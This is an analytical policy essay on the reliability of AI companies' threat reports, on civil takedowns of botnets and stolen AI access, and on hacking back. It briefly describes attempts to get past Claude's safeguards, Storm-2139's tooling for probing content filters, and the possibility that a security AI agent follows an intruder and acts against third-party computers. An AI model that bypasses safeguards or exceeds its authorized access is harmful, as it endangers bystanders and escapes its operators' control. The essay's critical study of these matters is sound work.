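In the September 2026 report, Anthropic writes that the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to extract the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, and gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Zhipu's employees then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they considered less well protected. This account makes Anthropic's newest product look safer than a competitor's. Anthropic admits that its own older model was an easier target,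 but the unnamed competitor cannot respond publicly without identifying itself, and readers cannot check the employees' opinion.

Companies have less reason to publicise what they missed than what they caught. Anthropic states that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or on Mythos, the version for vetted users. That is good news if its detectors work as well on those models as on older ones, but Anthropic could have made the same statement if the most skilled attackers had evaded them. A company could make such a claim more informative by publishing how often its own testers evade its detectors.

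OpenAI's June report shows how a company can have a stake in the political subject of a case. OpenAI needs the data centres that one campaign attacked, and the false data-leak story targeted OpenAI itself. The company acknowledged that the debate about data centres is legitimate and that the campaign exploited concerns Americans already had. It found that the posts got hardly any engagement, but a report by a large company can bring such posts to national attention, and residents who oppose a data centre for their own reasons may find their opponents associating them with Beijing. The evidence of a covert campaign seems good, but it has no bearing on whether data centres raise electricity prices.

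### The accusation against Alibaba

The conflict of interest is greatest when a company accuses a competitor. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen AI lab had used fake accounts to copy Claude's abilities by distillation. In September it said Alibaba was responsible for more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) repeated the figure.

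Distillation is legitimate with permission, but Anthropic objects to doing it covertly and on an industrial scale. It says Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning between special tags, and that Alibaba saved the results as training data for Qwen. Ordinary customers would be unlikely to send such an instruction millions of times, so the instruction is strong evidence that someone was copying Claude, but weaker evidence that it was Alibaba.

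The June and September figures are hard to compare. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If that count was complete, at least 122 million of the later 151 million came between 6 June and 31 July, averaging about 2.2 million a day. Traffic may have more than tripled after the period covered by the first accusation, or Anthropic may have later attributed more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. The higher average fits Anthropic's reported peak of nearly 3 million a day.

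The number of accounts is more puzzling. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* puts it at almost 25,000 for the June accusation. In September, Anthropic described a first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and a second pool of unstated size. It also found that some of the accounts carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. When several companies use the same resellers, an investigator has to decide which company sent each request, and Anthropic has not explained how it did this for the 151 million.

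Anthropic also reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build internal systems for developing AI. Its conversations with Claude might identify the company much more clearly than the account data could. Anthropic has high confidence in its attribution, and that confidence may well be justified, but the public cannot check the most important evidence.

Anthropic stood to gain if people believed its accusation against Alibaba. *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the US government to penalise organisations that use distillation and to clarify antitrust rules, and that Alibaba's shares fell 4.8% in Hong Kong after the accusation. But the accusation also had a downside for Anthropic. Osmonbekov (2026) linked it to whether the company can defend its lead, a question for investors in its planned share offering. A company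 about to sell shares has some reason not to announce that a competitor can copy its best product through fake accounts.

Alibaba has said very little. In July, Shopifreaks' *Alibaba bans employees from using Anthropic’s Claude Code as of July 10* (2026) noted that the company had not publicly addressed the June allegation, and in September Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Readers therefore have no specific denial to weigh against Anthropic's account, but the silence isn't an admission, especially since Alibaba was also suing the Pentagon over its inclusion on a list of firms linked to the Chinese military.

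Alibaba told employees to stop using Anthropic's Claude Code at work from 10 July, after security researchers alleged that the program contained hidden code to detect users in China or at Chinese AI labs. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that Alibaba put the program on a list of high-risk software. Alibaba had not confirmed the ban publicly, according to The Next Web's *Alibaba to ban Claude Code over alleged backdoor risk, source says* (2026). The allegation about the code, if true, would not rebut the one about distillation, but it would be relevant to how Anthropic gathers evidence for its accusations and how much its customers know about that.

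Others in China answered in more general terms. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common technique. Their newspaper, the *Global Times*, belongs to the Chinese Communist Party. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused of buying harvested Claude conversations. He is right that distillation is common, but his general defence of the technique doesn't address the more serious part of the charge, the use of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

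### What other companies and governments can confirm

On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA accused Chinese developers of systematically extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Their advisory named six companies, including Alibaba. It covers the models of four American companies, so it does more than repeat one competitor's complaint. But the American companies hold the logs, and the public can't tell how much the agencies found independently. According to Caixin Global (2026), the advisory mentions "millions of exchanges", which doesn't confirm the figure of 151 million.

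The US government is not neutral in a technology contest with China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets an earlier White House memo on distillation as an effort to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported that China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". But The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that Beijing's reply did not dispute the allegations against individual companies or the account of how they had routed their requests.

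A second company can provide a better check if it saw the same activity from a different position. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on hackers who stole data through hotel Wi-Fi. That September, Anthropic described a Russian-speaking operator who used the same method and asked Claude for help at nearly every stage. Microsoft's findings make it much more credible that the hotel attacks happened, but they can't confirm what the operator typed into Claude.

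Such checks lose value when one company depends on another. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024. Microsoft was well placed to see this, but it was also one of OpenAI's largest investors. When a company uses another's indicators to find matching accounts, a match shows that the same traces exist on both services, but not that the company that supplied the indicators interpreted them correctly. Companies that rely on one another for tips also have little incentive to announce that a partner got a case wrong.

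Industry bodies have a similar limit. Outsiders don't see what members of the Frontier Model Forum tell one another and can't tell whether a member disputed a finding before another published it. Competition law may also make companies cautious about sharing information. According to Noqta, Anthropic wants clearer antitrust guidance so that American labs can share more about distillation. Sharing evidence about fraudulent accounts would probably improve everyone's investigations. But if leading companies agreed on which customers to refuse, they could also hurt a legitimate competitor, which would have no more access to the evidence than the public does.

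## What happens when companies ask courts to let them seize criminal infrastructure?

In a civil takedown, a judge examines the company's evidence before the company acts, which doesn't happen with a ban or a public report. But the judge usually hears only one side, because the people who run the servers or domain names rarely come to court. Microsoft pioneered these cases in February 2010 with a suit against the Waledac spam botnet. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* now lists nearly 40 operations, though police forces led some.

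### From the complaint to the default judgment

Google's 2025 case against the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices, is a typical example. Google didn't know who the operators were, so it sued "Does 1–25". American courts accept such placeholder names until the plaintiff learns the real ones. The lawsuit can help identify the defendants, because a court can order hosting firms to hand over a customer's contact and billing details.

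To sue a botnet's operators, a company has to show that they broke a law that lets victims sue and that they harmed the company itself, not just the public. In *Google LLC v. Does 1-25* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, Google relied on two federal laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, generally requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and Google had refunded money for fraudulent ad traffic. RICO, which was written to fight organised crime, let Google treat the people who wrote the malware, ran the servers and sold the fake advertising as one enterprise.

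Microsoft often adds trademark claims, since phishing sites copy its logo and people with infected computers may blame Windows. When it acted against the TrickBot botnet in 2020, it also cited copyright and electronic privacy laws, according to *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026). Hogan-Burney and Ramsey, who both worked on these cases for Microsoft, describe the strategy in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023) as applying old principles of tort and property to digital systems, and call it imperfect but effective.

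Google filed its request under seal and asked for a temporary restraining order ex parte, meaning without notice to the defendants. Federal rules allow such an order only if the company shows that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the defendants could be heard, and its lawyer must explain in writing why they should not be notified. The judge granted the order on 30 May 2025. These orders normally expire after 14 days, but a judge can extend them once for another 14 without the defendants' consent, and Google's lasted the full 28.

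Google also had to post a $75,000 bond. A bond is meant to compensate a defendant if the court later decides it should not have issued the order.

To take over a domain, a company needs help from the registry, which keeps the master list of domains with a given ending, such as .com. The court ordered the registries to move the BadBox domains to a registrar (a firm that manages domain names for their owners) of Google's choice, normally within three business days. Google could then direct the domains to its own servers. When an infected device contacts a redirected domain for instructions, it reaches a "sinkhole", a server that records the connection but sends no criminal commands. The company can use these records to help internet providers find and warn the device's owner.

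The court was less forceful with hosting companies. It let Google send them the order and ask them to use their "best efforts" to block traffic and disable servers, and to keep quiet about it until they had finished.

The defendants officially learn of the case only when the company gives them notice, or "serves" them. The BadBox judge allowed Google to do this by email and by publishing the papers on a website, because ordinary methods would have been futile. In a June 2026 case against the operators of two malware families, Microsoft posted an online notice warning the defendants that they could lose by default if they did not respond. A criminal whose domains have stopped working will probably look for the reason, but an innocent person who rarely uses one of the domains may never see the notice.

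The court then holds a hearing at which the defendants can object. In a 2020 phishing case, the judge scheduled a telephone hearing for nine days after the temporary order, according to Law360's *Microsoft Sues To Block 'COVID-19 Themed' Phishing Scheme*. If the company succeeds, the judge issues a preliminary injunction, which normally lasts until the case ends. Google got one on 27 June.

Most defendants never respond, since appearing in an American court could lead to their arrest. The company then asks for a default judgment, which a court can grant against a party that doesn't defend itself. In *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014), a federal magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Virginia recommended ruling against a man whom Microsoft accused of running a botnet. Nobody objected in almost three months. The district judge reviewed the recommendation, found it accurate and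 adopted Microsoft's draft order as the permanent injunction.

In one exception, two Russians whom Google accused of running the Glupteba botnet hired a lawyer and persuaded the judge to cancel a default. They argued that Google had not served them properly, that the court had no power over them and that they had good defences. According to SDNY Blog, the judge later entered a default judgment against them.

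### What can a judge test when nobody argues the other side?

A judge who hears only from the company can still ask questions, compare the evidence with the list of domains and refuse part of the request. In 2021 a federal court in New York considered Microsoft's unopposed claims against the operators of Necurs, a botnet that had infected over nine million computers. Justia's *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* records that the court granted the motion only "in part", with judgment on five of the claims, but made the preliminary injunction permanent.

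However, the judge has no independent way to find facts that the company has missed or left out. In the BadBox injunction, the court found that "no countervailing factors" weighed against Google's request. That was probably right, since nobody has a legitimate interest in running a botnet. But if one of the domains had also hosted an honest business, the court might not have learned of it, because the business's owner, the person most likely to raise it, wasn't in court.

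| Question for the judge | What the company can offer | Who could best challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| Do criminals use this domain? | Malware samples and traffic records | The defendants, or another security company |
| Does anyone else use it? | The results of its own search | The domain's owner and customers |
| Is the service provider to blame? | Reports of abuse that the provider ignored | The provider |
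| Will the redirection work as planned? | A plan by its own engineers | The provider's engineers |

The BadBox injunction includes a safeguard for bystanders. If a hosting company finds content unrelated to the defendants on a listed domain, it must move the content to a new domain and notify the owner. The notice refers the owner to the lawyers for Google, which requested the seizure.

Legal arguments also go unchallenged. In its case against Storm-2139, Microsoft wanted to show that people in Iran, Vietnam and elsewhere had enough connection to Virginia for a court there to hear the case. It noted that they had used a .org address and that the organisation that runs .org is in Reston, Virginia. If that were enough by itself, a Virginia court could hear cases against owners of .org websites almost anywhere. Microsoft also had better arguments, such as the group's use of a server in Virginia,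 but a defence lawyer would surely have attacked the .org argument.

When the government takes down a botnet, it often has to meet a different test. The Justice Department has used search and seizure warrants for many of its operations, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024), because the Fourth Amendment generally requires them. A warrant requires probable cause to believe that a search will find evidence of a crime or that the property is subject to seizure. Like the company's procedure, this one is normally one-sided, because the judge grants the warrant without hearing from the suspect. But prosecutors are public officials who answer to the government, while a company's lawyers work for a business that may be suing a supplier or competitor.

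### The No-IP seizure of 2014

Microsoft's best-documented mistake came in a case against Vitalwerks, a company in Reno, Nevada, that was easy to find. Vitalwerks runs No-IP, a service that gives a fixed name to a device whose numerical internet address keeps changing. People use it to reach a home security camera or a small website, but criminals were also using it to control infected computers.

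On 19 June 2014 Microsoft sued Vitalwerks together with two men, a Kuwaiti and an Algerian, whom it accused of creating and spreading the malware. Boscovich, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, wrote that the company had detected the two malware families more than 7.4 million times in a year. Some of those detections may have been on the same computer, so the number of infected computers could be lower. He also complained that No-IP had not done enough about abuse despite many reports from security researchers.

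Microsoft targeted 18,472 hostnames, the individual names that customers create under a No-IP domain, according to CRN's *Microsoft Gives Back Some Domains Seized From No-IP.com*. A registry controls only whole domains, so it can't hand over a single customer's hostname. Without No-IP's help, Microsoft had to take over all 23 domains. EFF explained that Microsoft planned to redirect the hostnames linked to malware and let the others work as before.

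The judge approved this on 26 June without hearing from Vitalwerks. Techdirt's *Dangerous Ruling* quotes the order as finding "good cause" to restrain the company. Four days later, Microsoft took over the domains, and legitimate customers lost service as well. No-IP (2014) said the takeover disrupted nearly five million hostnames belonging to 1.8 million customers. If these figures are right, Microsoft was targeting only about one in 270 of the hostnames that went down.

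The 1.8 million figure comes from a party to the dispute, and it seems to cover all customers of the seized domains, including the few spreading malware. Microsoft acknowledged only that "a number of" customers had lost service because of a "technical error". It did not publish its own count, but the outage was almost certainly very large.

One customer, a student of mobile game design, had just released an app that stopped working. Users gave it bad reviews, and a corrected version took almost a week to appear. Another customer lost the connection to the camera he used to watch over his elderly father.

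Microsoft could not restore the service itself, so after about two days it began to return the domains. eWeek's *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* reported No-IP's 3 July announcement that it controlled all 23 domains again and that every user should be back online by the next day. The companies announced a settlement on 9 July. Microsoft said it was confident that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved with the malware, and the two companies agreed to disable the malicious hostnames permanently. Neither company's announcement mentions compensation for customers.

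A year later, the court awarded Microsoft $750,000 from the two men and barred them from targeting its customers. Courthouse News called the ruling a summary judgment, but Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Mutairi et al* called it a default judgment.

The usual reason for secrecy, that suspects could move their servers, was weak here because Vitalwerks was an established business in the same state as the court. Microsoft might have feared that a warning would leak to the criminals, or that Vitalwerks would ignore it as it had allegedly ignored others. Yet by Microsoft's own account, Vitalwerks took "immediate corrective action" once it saw the evidence. No-IP complained in *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) that Microsoft had gone to court in secret and had not reported the abuse to its staff. If Microsoft had shown Vitalwerks the list of 18,472 hostnames under a short court order to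 keep it confidential, engineers could probably have blocked those hostnames and left the others alone.

A bond would have done little for the customers. It covers only the parties to the lawsuit, and even if customers could have claimed a share, Google's $75,000 bond split among 1.8 million people would come to about four cents each.

No-IP's case doesn't show how often takedowns affect innocent people. It became famous because so many people lost service at once and a company with its own lawyers spoke for them. The owner of a single wrongly seized domain would attract much less attention. In its history of its operations, Microsoft claims success against the malware but doesn't mention the outage.

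### The first big case about stolen access to AI

Microsoft used the same legal method to protect its AI services when it sued members of Storm-2139 on 19 December 2024. It had discovered the group's activity that summer. According to CyberScoop, some of the stolen API keys belonged to companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The case went to Michael Nachmanoff, a federal judge in Virginia, and Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists it as a trademark case.

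The group's creators wrote the software, its providers adapted it and sold access, and its users made pictures, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) describes a relay that passed users' requests to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with stolen credentials. Other software helped users find which phrases the safety filters blocked and remove the data that marks an image as AI-generated. The complaint alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images.

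Microsoft could cancel a stolen key to its own service without a judge's permission, but it needed a court order to seize the website that it said the group used to sell access. It based its request on the same hacking and organised-crime laws that Google later used against BadBox, along with trademark law, the law against bypassing copyright protection, and two claims under Virginia law. One of the Virginia claims was trespass to chattels, an old claim against people who interfere with someone else's movable property, in this case Microsoft's computers.

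The court issued a temporary order and then a preliminary injunction, and made the case public in January 2025. Members of the group began to speculate about who the ten unnamed defendants were and to blame one another. Some posted the names, personal details and photographs of Microsoft's lawyers. Suspected members also emailed the lawyers to accuse others, though an anonymous email from one suspect is weak evidence against another. Microsoft presents these reactions as evidence that the lawsuit was a powerful deterrent. The messages show that members were worried, but worried members may become more careful rather than quit.

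On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its announcement included a screenshot of a LinkedIn profile that it attributed to the man in Iran, next to an anonymous forum post that linked to a profile under the same first name. Microsoft did not explain there how it had confirmed that the profile belonged to the right person. It may well have had better evidence, such as records from companies whose services the group had used, but no opposing lawyer appears to have tested that evidence before Microsoft published the names.

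Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States, one in Illinois and one in Florida, but kept their names secret to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the person in Illinois for the same reason, though it can bring them again. As a result, the people American police could most easily arrest stayed anonymous, while Microsoft publicly accused people abroad who have much less chance to defend themselves in Virginia. This probably helped the investigations but hurt anyone Microsoft had misidentified.

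Some of the remaining defendants had done much less than others. Microsoft accuses three unnamed users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, of gaining unlawful access to its systems, but says they did not appear to have made anything that violated its content rules. They might still owe damages for unauthorised access, but it would be unfair to publicly associate them with a ring that made sexual images of celebrities.

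The outcome is unclear. Microsoft took the website offline and wrote that it was preparing criminal referrals to authorities in the United States and abroad. Almost two years after the lawsuit began, there seems to be no public report of a final judgment or an arrest. In its list of operations, Microsoft says the seizure cut off the group's revenue but gives no figures. In other cases, it reports that investigators arrested people in Nigeria in December 2025 over a phishing service called RaccoonO365, and that an Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing group to two to three years in prison in February 2026.

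### Google's disruption unit and the IPIDEA case

In August 2025, Google announced a unit to disrupt attackers. It had carried out only a few takedowns until then. Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group said the unit would look for "legal and ethical disruption", and that defenders had to do more than react to attacks. In *Google Sharpens its Cyber Knife*, Uren suspected that the company wanted to try bolder methods, because Joyce spoke at a conference about hacking back.

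The unit's first known operation, in January 2026, was fairly conventional. It targeted IPIDEA, which *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal* (Uren, 2026) describes as the world's largest residential proxy network. Such a network lets paying customers send internet traffic through other people's home connections, so an attacker looks like an ordinary household. Some people agree to this for money, but most don't know about it because the software came preinstalled on a device or hidden in an app. IPIDEA paid app developers to include its code.

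Google obtained court orders to take down domains that IPIDEA used to run its network and advertise its products. It also analysed IPIDEA's code and shared the results with police, researchers and other platforms. Google found more than 600 Android apps and over 3,000 Windows programs that appeared to connect to the network, and used the findings to improve its protections for Android. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the operation would remove more than nine million Android devices from the network. Much of this effect probably came from Google's control over Android's security software rather than from the court orders, so a company without such a platform could not expect the same result from seizing the domains alone.

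The evidence that criminals used IPIDEA is strong. In one week in January, Google observed more than 550 groups of attackers on the network, including some linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. But Google claimed only that bad actors "overwhelmingly" used the service, so some customers may have been honest. Businesses also use residential proxies to check prices or test how their websites look in other countries. A judge would want to know how many of IPIDEA's customers did this, and Google had little reason to look for them.

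In *Civil Takedowns*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Sezaneh Seymour argues that such operations should become much more common. Everyone benefits when a company stops a botnet, but the company pays for the lawyers and the investigation, so only a few rich firms attempt takedowns. Seymour also blames inconsistent filing requirements and judges who vary widely in technical knowledge for how rare takedowns are. She told Uren that talk of hacking back was "a distraction" from making them quicker and easier.

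Seymour proposes standard forms for evidence, which the government could introduce without waiting for Congress, and a special court for takedowns. She would allow quick, reversible measures on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence for permanent ones. This distinction is sensible, but reversible measures can still do lasting harm. Although Microsoft reversed the No-IP seizure within days, the student still had the bad reviews from the outage.

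The judge in the No-IP case took only seven days to grant Microsoft's request, so judges may also cause less of the delay than Seymour suggests when she says the legal process can take months. A company probably spends most of that time preparing its evidence, and standard forms might help more than a new court. Seymour models her proposed court on the one that approves foreign intelligence surveillance, which usually hears only from the government. After years of criticism, Congress made it easier in 2015 for that court to appoint outsiders to argue against the government in important cases. Without a similar provision, a takedown court would have more expertise than an ordinary judge but would still hear only one side.

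Raghavan and colleagues rate the legal risk to a company as low for civil takedowns and high for breaking into an attacker's servers. They work at Crowell & Moring, which has represented Microsoft in takedown cases, so they know the procedure well but have a commercial interest in recommending it.

### How long do the effects last?

Some operators rebuild even after a court has forbidden it. Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam, sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts to other criminals. Microsoft reports that its action against the group reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60%, but the defendants ignored the injunction and reopened their marketplace at a new domain. In July 2024, a law firm representing Microsoft announced another injunction (Cahill, 2024), and Microsoft then seized the new domain too. Courts can punish people who violate an injunction for contempt, but this is not much of a threat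 to people whom American authorities can't reach.

To respond faster, Microsoft has asked courts in several cases to appoint a monitor, who oversees the case and lets the company seize new domains without starting again. Microsoft first went to court against the Russian hacking group Forest Blizzard in August 2016, and the monitor in that case served until March 2025. The seizures may have made the group's work slower and more expensive, but it was still operating in 2024, when it was one of the five groups whose ChatGPT accounts OpenAI closed.

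TrickBot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, also survived. In October 2020 Microsoft obtained an order against its servers and within days reported disabling 94% of them. The US military's Cyber Command was attacking TrickBot at about the same time, so the effects of the two operations are hard to separate. The operators were spreading malware again within months and did not shut the botnet down until early 2022. Still, Microsoft acted three weeks before a presidential election to prevent attacks on voting systems, and a disruption of a few weeks could have been enough for that.

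Police did more damage to Emotet, another botnet that helped spread ransomware. In January 2021 they seized its servers in several countries, and that April they used the botnet's own update system to remove the malware from infected computers. Emotet returned in November, when computers infected with TrickBot, which had survived its own takedown, began installing a new version of it. Microsoft's list of operations includes both cases but doesn't mention that the botnets recovered.

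The best measurements of how seizures affect crime come from takedowns of DDoS-for-hire sites, whose customers pay to have a website flooded with traffic until it stops working. Governments led these operations, but they seized domains in much the same way companies do. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) compared the number of attacks before and after several police operations. Takedowns of single sites led to short declines. After the FBI seized a group of sites and prosecutors charged several suspects in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks.

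*Assessing the Aftermath* (Anh Vu and colleagues, 2025) studied a larger international operation that began in December 2022. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day. Their new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visitors, which suggests that customers had trouble finding them or no longer trusted them. Attacks around the world fell by 20–40%, but for six weeks at most. When police seized more sites a few months later, all of them came back and the number of attacks hardly changed.

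Other kinds of takedown may work better than these studies suggest. A DDoS site is easy to rebuild, but a botnet operator who loses control of millions of computers has to infect new ones. According to Microsoft, the operators of ZeroAccess, a botnet used for advertising fraud, abandoned it after a takedown in December 2013. But companies choose which successes to publicise, and Uren notes that reliable figures are lacking even for ransomware, where police have carried out many takedowns.

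Nobody has published comparable measurements for stolen access to AI. Researchers could track the number and price of stolen keys for sale, since a successful takedown should reduce the supply or raise the price for a while. The trade continued after the action against Storm-2139. In September 2026, Anthropic described hackers who ran whole campaigns on other people's API keys.

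## Should companies be allowed to break into attackers' computers?

Seizing a domain can cut criminals off from their victims, but the criminals keep their own computers and any data they have stolen. To delete the data or disable the computers, someone has to break in. FBI agents broke into the computers of Hive, a ransomware gang, and for months collected the keys that unlocked victims' files and passed them to the victims. This spared the victims about $130 million in ransom demands, the Justice Department announced in January 2023. A security company that did the same on its own initiative would have committed a crime. In August 2026 President Trump ordered the government to set up a programme under which selected companies could do such work for it.

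### Where lawful defence ends

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Google and Microsoft rely on in their takedown suits, makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorization and take information from it. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorization by sending a program or command. The Act covers practically any computer connected to the internet, including many abroad. It makes no exception for victims, so a company that breaks into a thief's server to delete its own stolen files commits much the same offence as the thief.

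In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Act by ruling that using an authorized account for an improper purpose does not by itself violate it. Raghavan and colleagues doubt that this helps a company that wants to hack back, since the company never had permission to enter the attacker's system. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to monitor their own networks, exchange threat indicators and defend their own systems, but not to attack anyone else's.

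As a rule of thumb, a company may do a great deal inside its own network and very little outside it. The table shows how this applies to four techniques that Raghavan and colleagues discuss.

| Technique | Usually lawful | Legally risky |
|---|---|---|
| A decoy website for scammers | Recording what they type and the address they connect from | Planting software that reports from their device |
| A canary token, a hidden tripwire in a file | An alert when an intruder opens the file on the company's network | Further alerts after the intruder has copied the file elsewhere |
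| Mapping a network | Scanning the company's own devices | Scanning the attacker's |
| A flaw in a gang's ransomware | Using it to clean the company's own systems | Using it to attack the gang's servers |

The canary token is the hardest of these to classify. The company puts the file on its own server and the thief takes it, so nobody at the company breaks into anything. But the token then transmits from a computer that the company has no right to use and that might belong to another victim.

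An AI agent can also break into someone else's computer without anyone having decided that it should. Companies increasingly use such agents to look for intruders and respond to them. If an attacker has taken over a switch or server inside the company's network, an agent may follow the connection out of the network and act against a third party's computer. The company would still be liable for what its agent did.

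### From the Baker–Kerr debate to letters of marque

In 2012 two American lawyers debated online whether the Act already allowed some hacking back. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, pointed out that the Act doesn't define "authorization" and argued that a company's right to its stolen data might be enough to let it follow the data onto the thief's computer. Orin Kerr, a law professor, replied that the Act protects computers, so only someone with rights over a computer can authorize access to it. On his view, owning a file doesn't entitle a company to enter the computer that holds it, just as owning a stolen bicycle doesn't entitle someone to break into the garage where it's kept. Kerr's reading is safer for a company to follow, and no court appears to have adopted Baker's.

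Tom Graves, then a Republican congressman from Georgia, tried to change the law by introducing the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that both attempts failed. The bills would have given companies an affirmative defence, meaning that a defendant admits the act but avoids conviction by proving a justification. After notifying the FBI, a company could have entered an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt an attack in progress, but it could not have destroyed other people's data. The defence applied only to criminal charges, so anyone whose computer a company entered by mistake could still have sued.

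Other proposals revive letters of marque, which governments once issued to let private shipowners capture enemy vessels. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to grant them. In August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to let the president issue them against foreign cybercriminals. The old practice had a safeguard that would be hard to reproduce online. A privateer had to bring a captured ship before a prize court, where its owner could get it back by showing that the capture was unlawful. A company that wipes a server has nothing to bring before a court, and the server's owner may never learn who did it.

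The Trump administration moved towards the idea gradually. In its March 2026 cybersecurity strategy, it promised to "unleash the private sector", but National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said soon afterwards that he did not mean companies conducting offensive campaigns. Defense One (2026) found that many federal contractors supported a bigger role for industry but were unsure where defence ended and offence began.

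### What private hackers could add

Supporters point first to the scale of the problem. American consumers reported losing $20.8 billion to cybercrime last year, according to a White House fact sheet cited in The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* (2026). Companies also own most of the world's online infrastructure, as Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes, and CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* says some have intelligence capabilities close to a state's. It seems wasteful not to use such skilled people when the police have more cases than they can handle.

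But a government that needs more skill can buy it without letting companies carry out the break-ins. Nick Leiserson made this point in a discussion summarised in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). He said companies have long supplied tools and equipment that American forces use, and the new step is to tell them to "do the operations yourself". He could see a good reason for this if only contractors could be ready within a year, but he would then have expected a large budget, which the administration had not presented.

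Speed is a better argument for hacking back, at least in principle. One ShinyHunters attack took about three hours, and a company that watched such an attack unfold could respond in minutes. However, this argument only supports letting companies act without approval. If they need approval, officials must also check that an operation won't disrupt another agency's work, such as an investigation that is about to lead to an indictment. Leiserson doubted that the government could make these checks and still act quickly. A supervised programme would probably be too slow to stop an attack that lasts hours, but it could still be useful against scam compounds and botnets that operate for months.

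Supporters also hope to deter criminals who are beyond the reach of American police. How well this works depends on how often operations succeed. Suppose a gang takes in $500,000 a month, and a break-in costs it two weeks of income and $50,000 in new equipment. The gang loses $300,000, which is 5% of its annual income if this happens once a year and 60% if it happens every month. It would probably treat one break-in a year as a nuisance, but might do something else if they happened every month. Most of the DDoS-for-hire sites returned within a day of being seized, which suggests that occasional operations won't deter many people. A campaign large enough to deter criminals would also create many more chances to hit the wrong computer.

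### Bystanders, retaliation and foreign courts

According to Raghavan and colleagues, attackers hijack corporate servers, university networks and personal devices, and disabling one customer's virtual machine in a cloud data centre may affect other customers on the same hardware. Even a small risk per machine adds up. If an operation disables 40 hijacked machines, and each has an independent 2% chance of running something important, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

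Defenders of break-ins can reply that the owner of a hijacked machine is already a victim and benefits when someone removes the malware, as police did for people whose computers Emotet had infected. This argument is persuasive for a narrow step that engineers have tested in advance, such as deleting one known program. It is much less persuasive for wiping a server, because an outsider rarely knows what else is on it.

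A company might also misjudge who the attacker is. Jason Kikta, a security specialist who took part in the same discussion as Leiserson, called it "farcical" to think that private companies could attribute attacks better than the National Security Agency. He is probably right in general, but an AI company that has read a scammer's prompts may know things about the scam that no intelligence agency does. A defender also doesn't always need to know who runs a server to see that it is sending commands to malware. The operator's identity matters much more when the operator might be a foreign state.

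In 2024, the China-based hacking group Flax Typhoon flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic when they disrupted its botnet. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the hackers gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI, and a private company could not expect the same caution. CSIS reports that companies also worry about violence against their staff, particularly by drug cartels. The law firm Steptoe warns that foreign retaliation could hit companies that had nothing to do with an operation.

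Some former officials and analysts think Washington has been too cautious. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) quotes Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Barack Obama's White House. He suggested that operations against Russian gangs could "call the Russians' bluff", because Moscow would have to either admit its ties to a gang or let it take the damage. He added that the United States would need to choose its targets carefully, since a company that accidentally hit Russian intelligence officers could cause a much more serious confrontation. His argument is about what a government might gain by taking a calculated risk, and it does not support letting a company take that risk on everyone's behalf.

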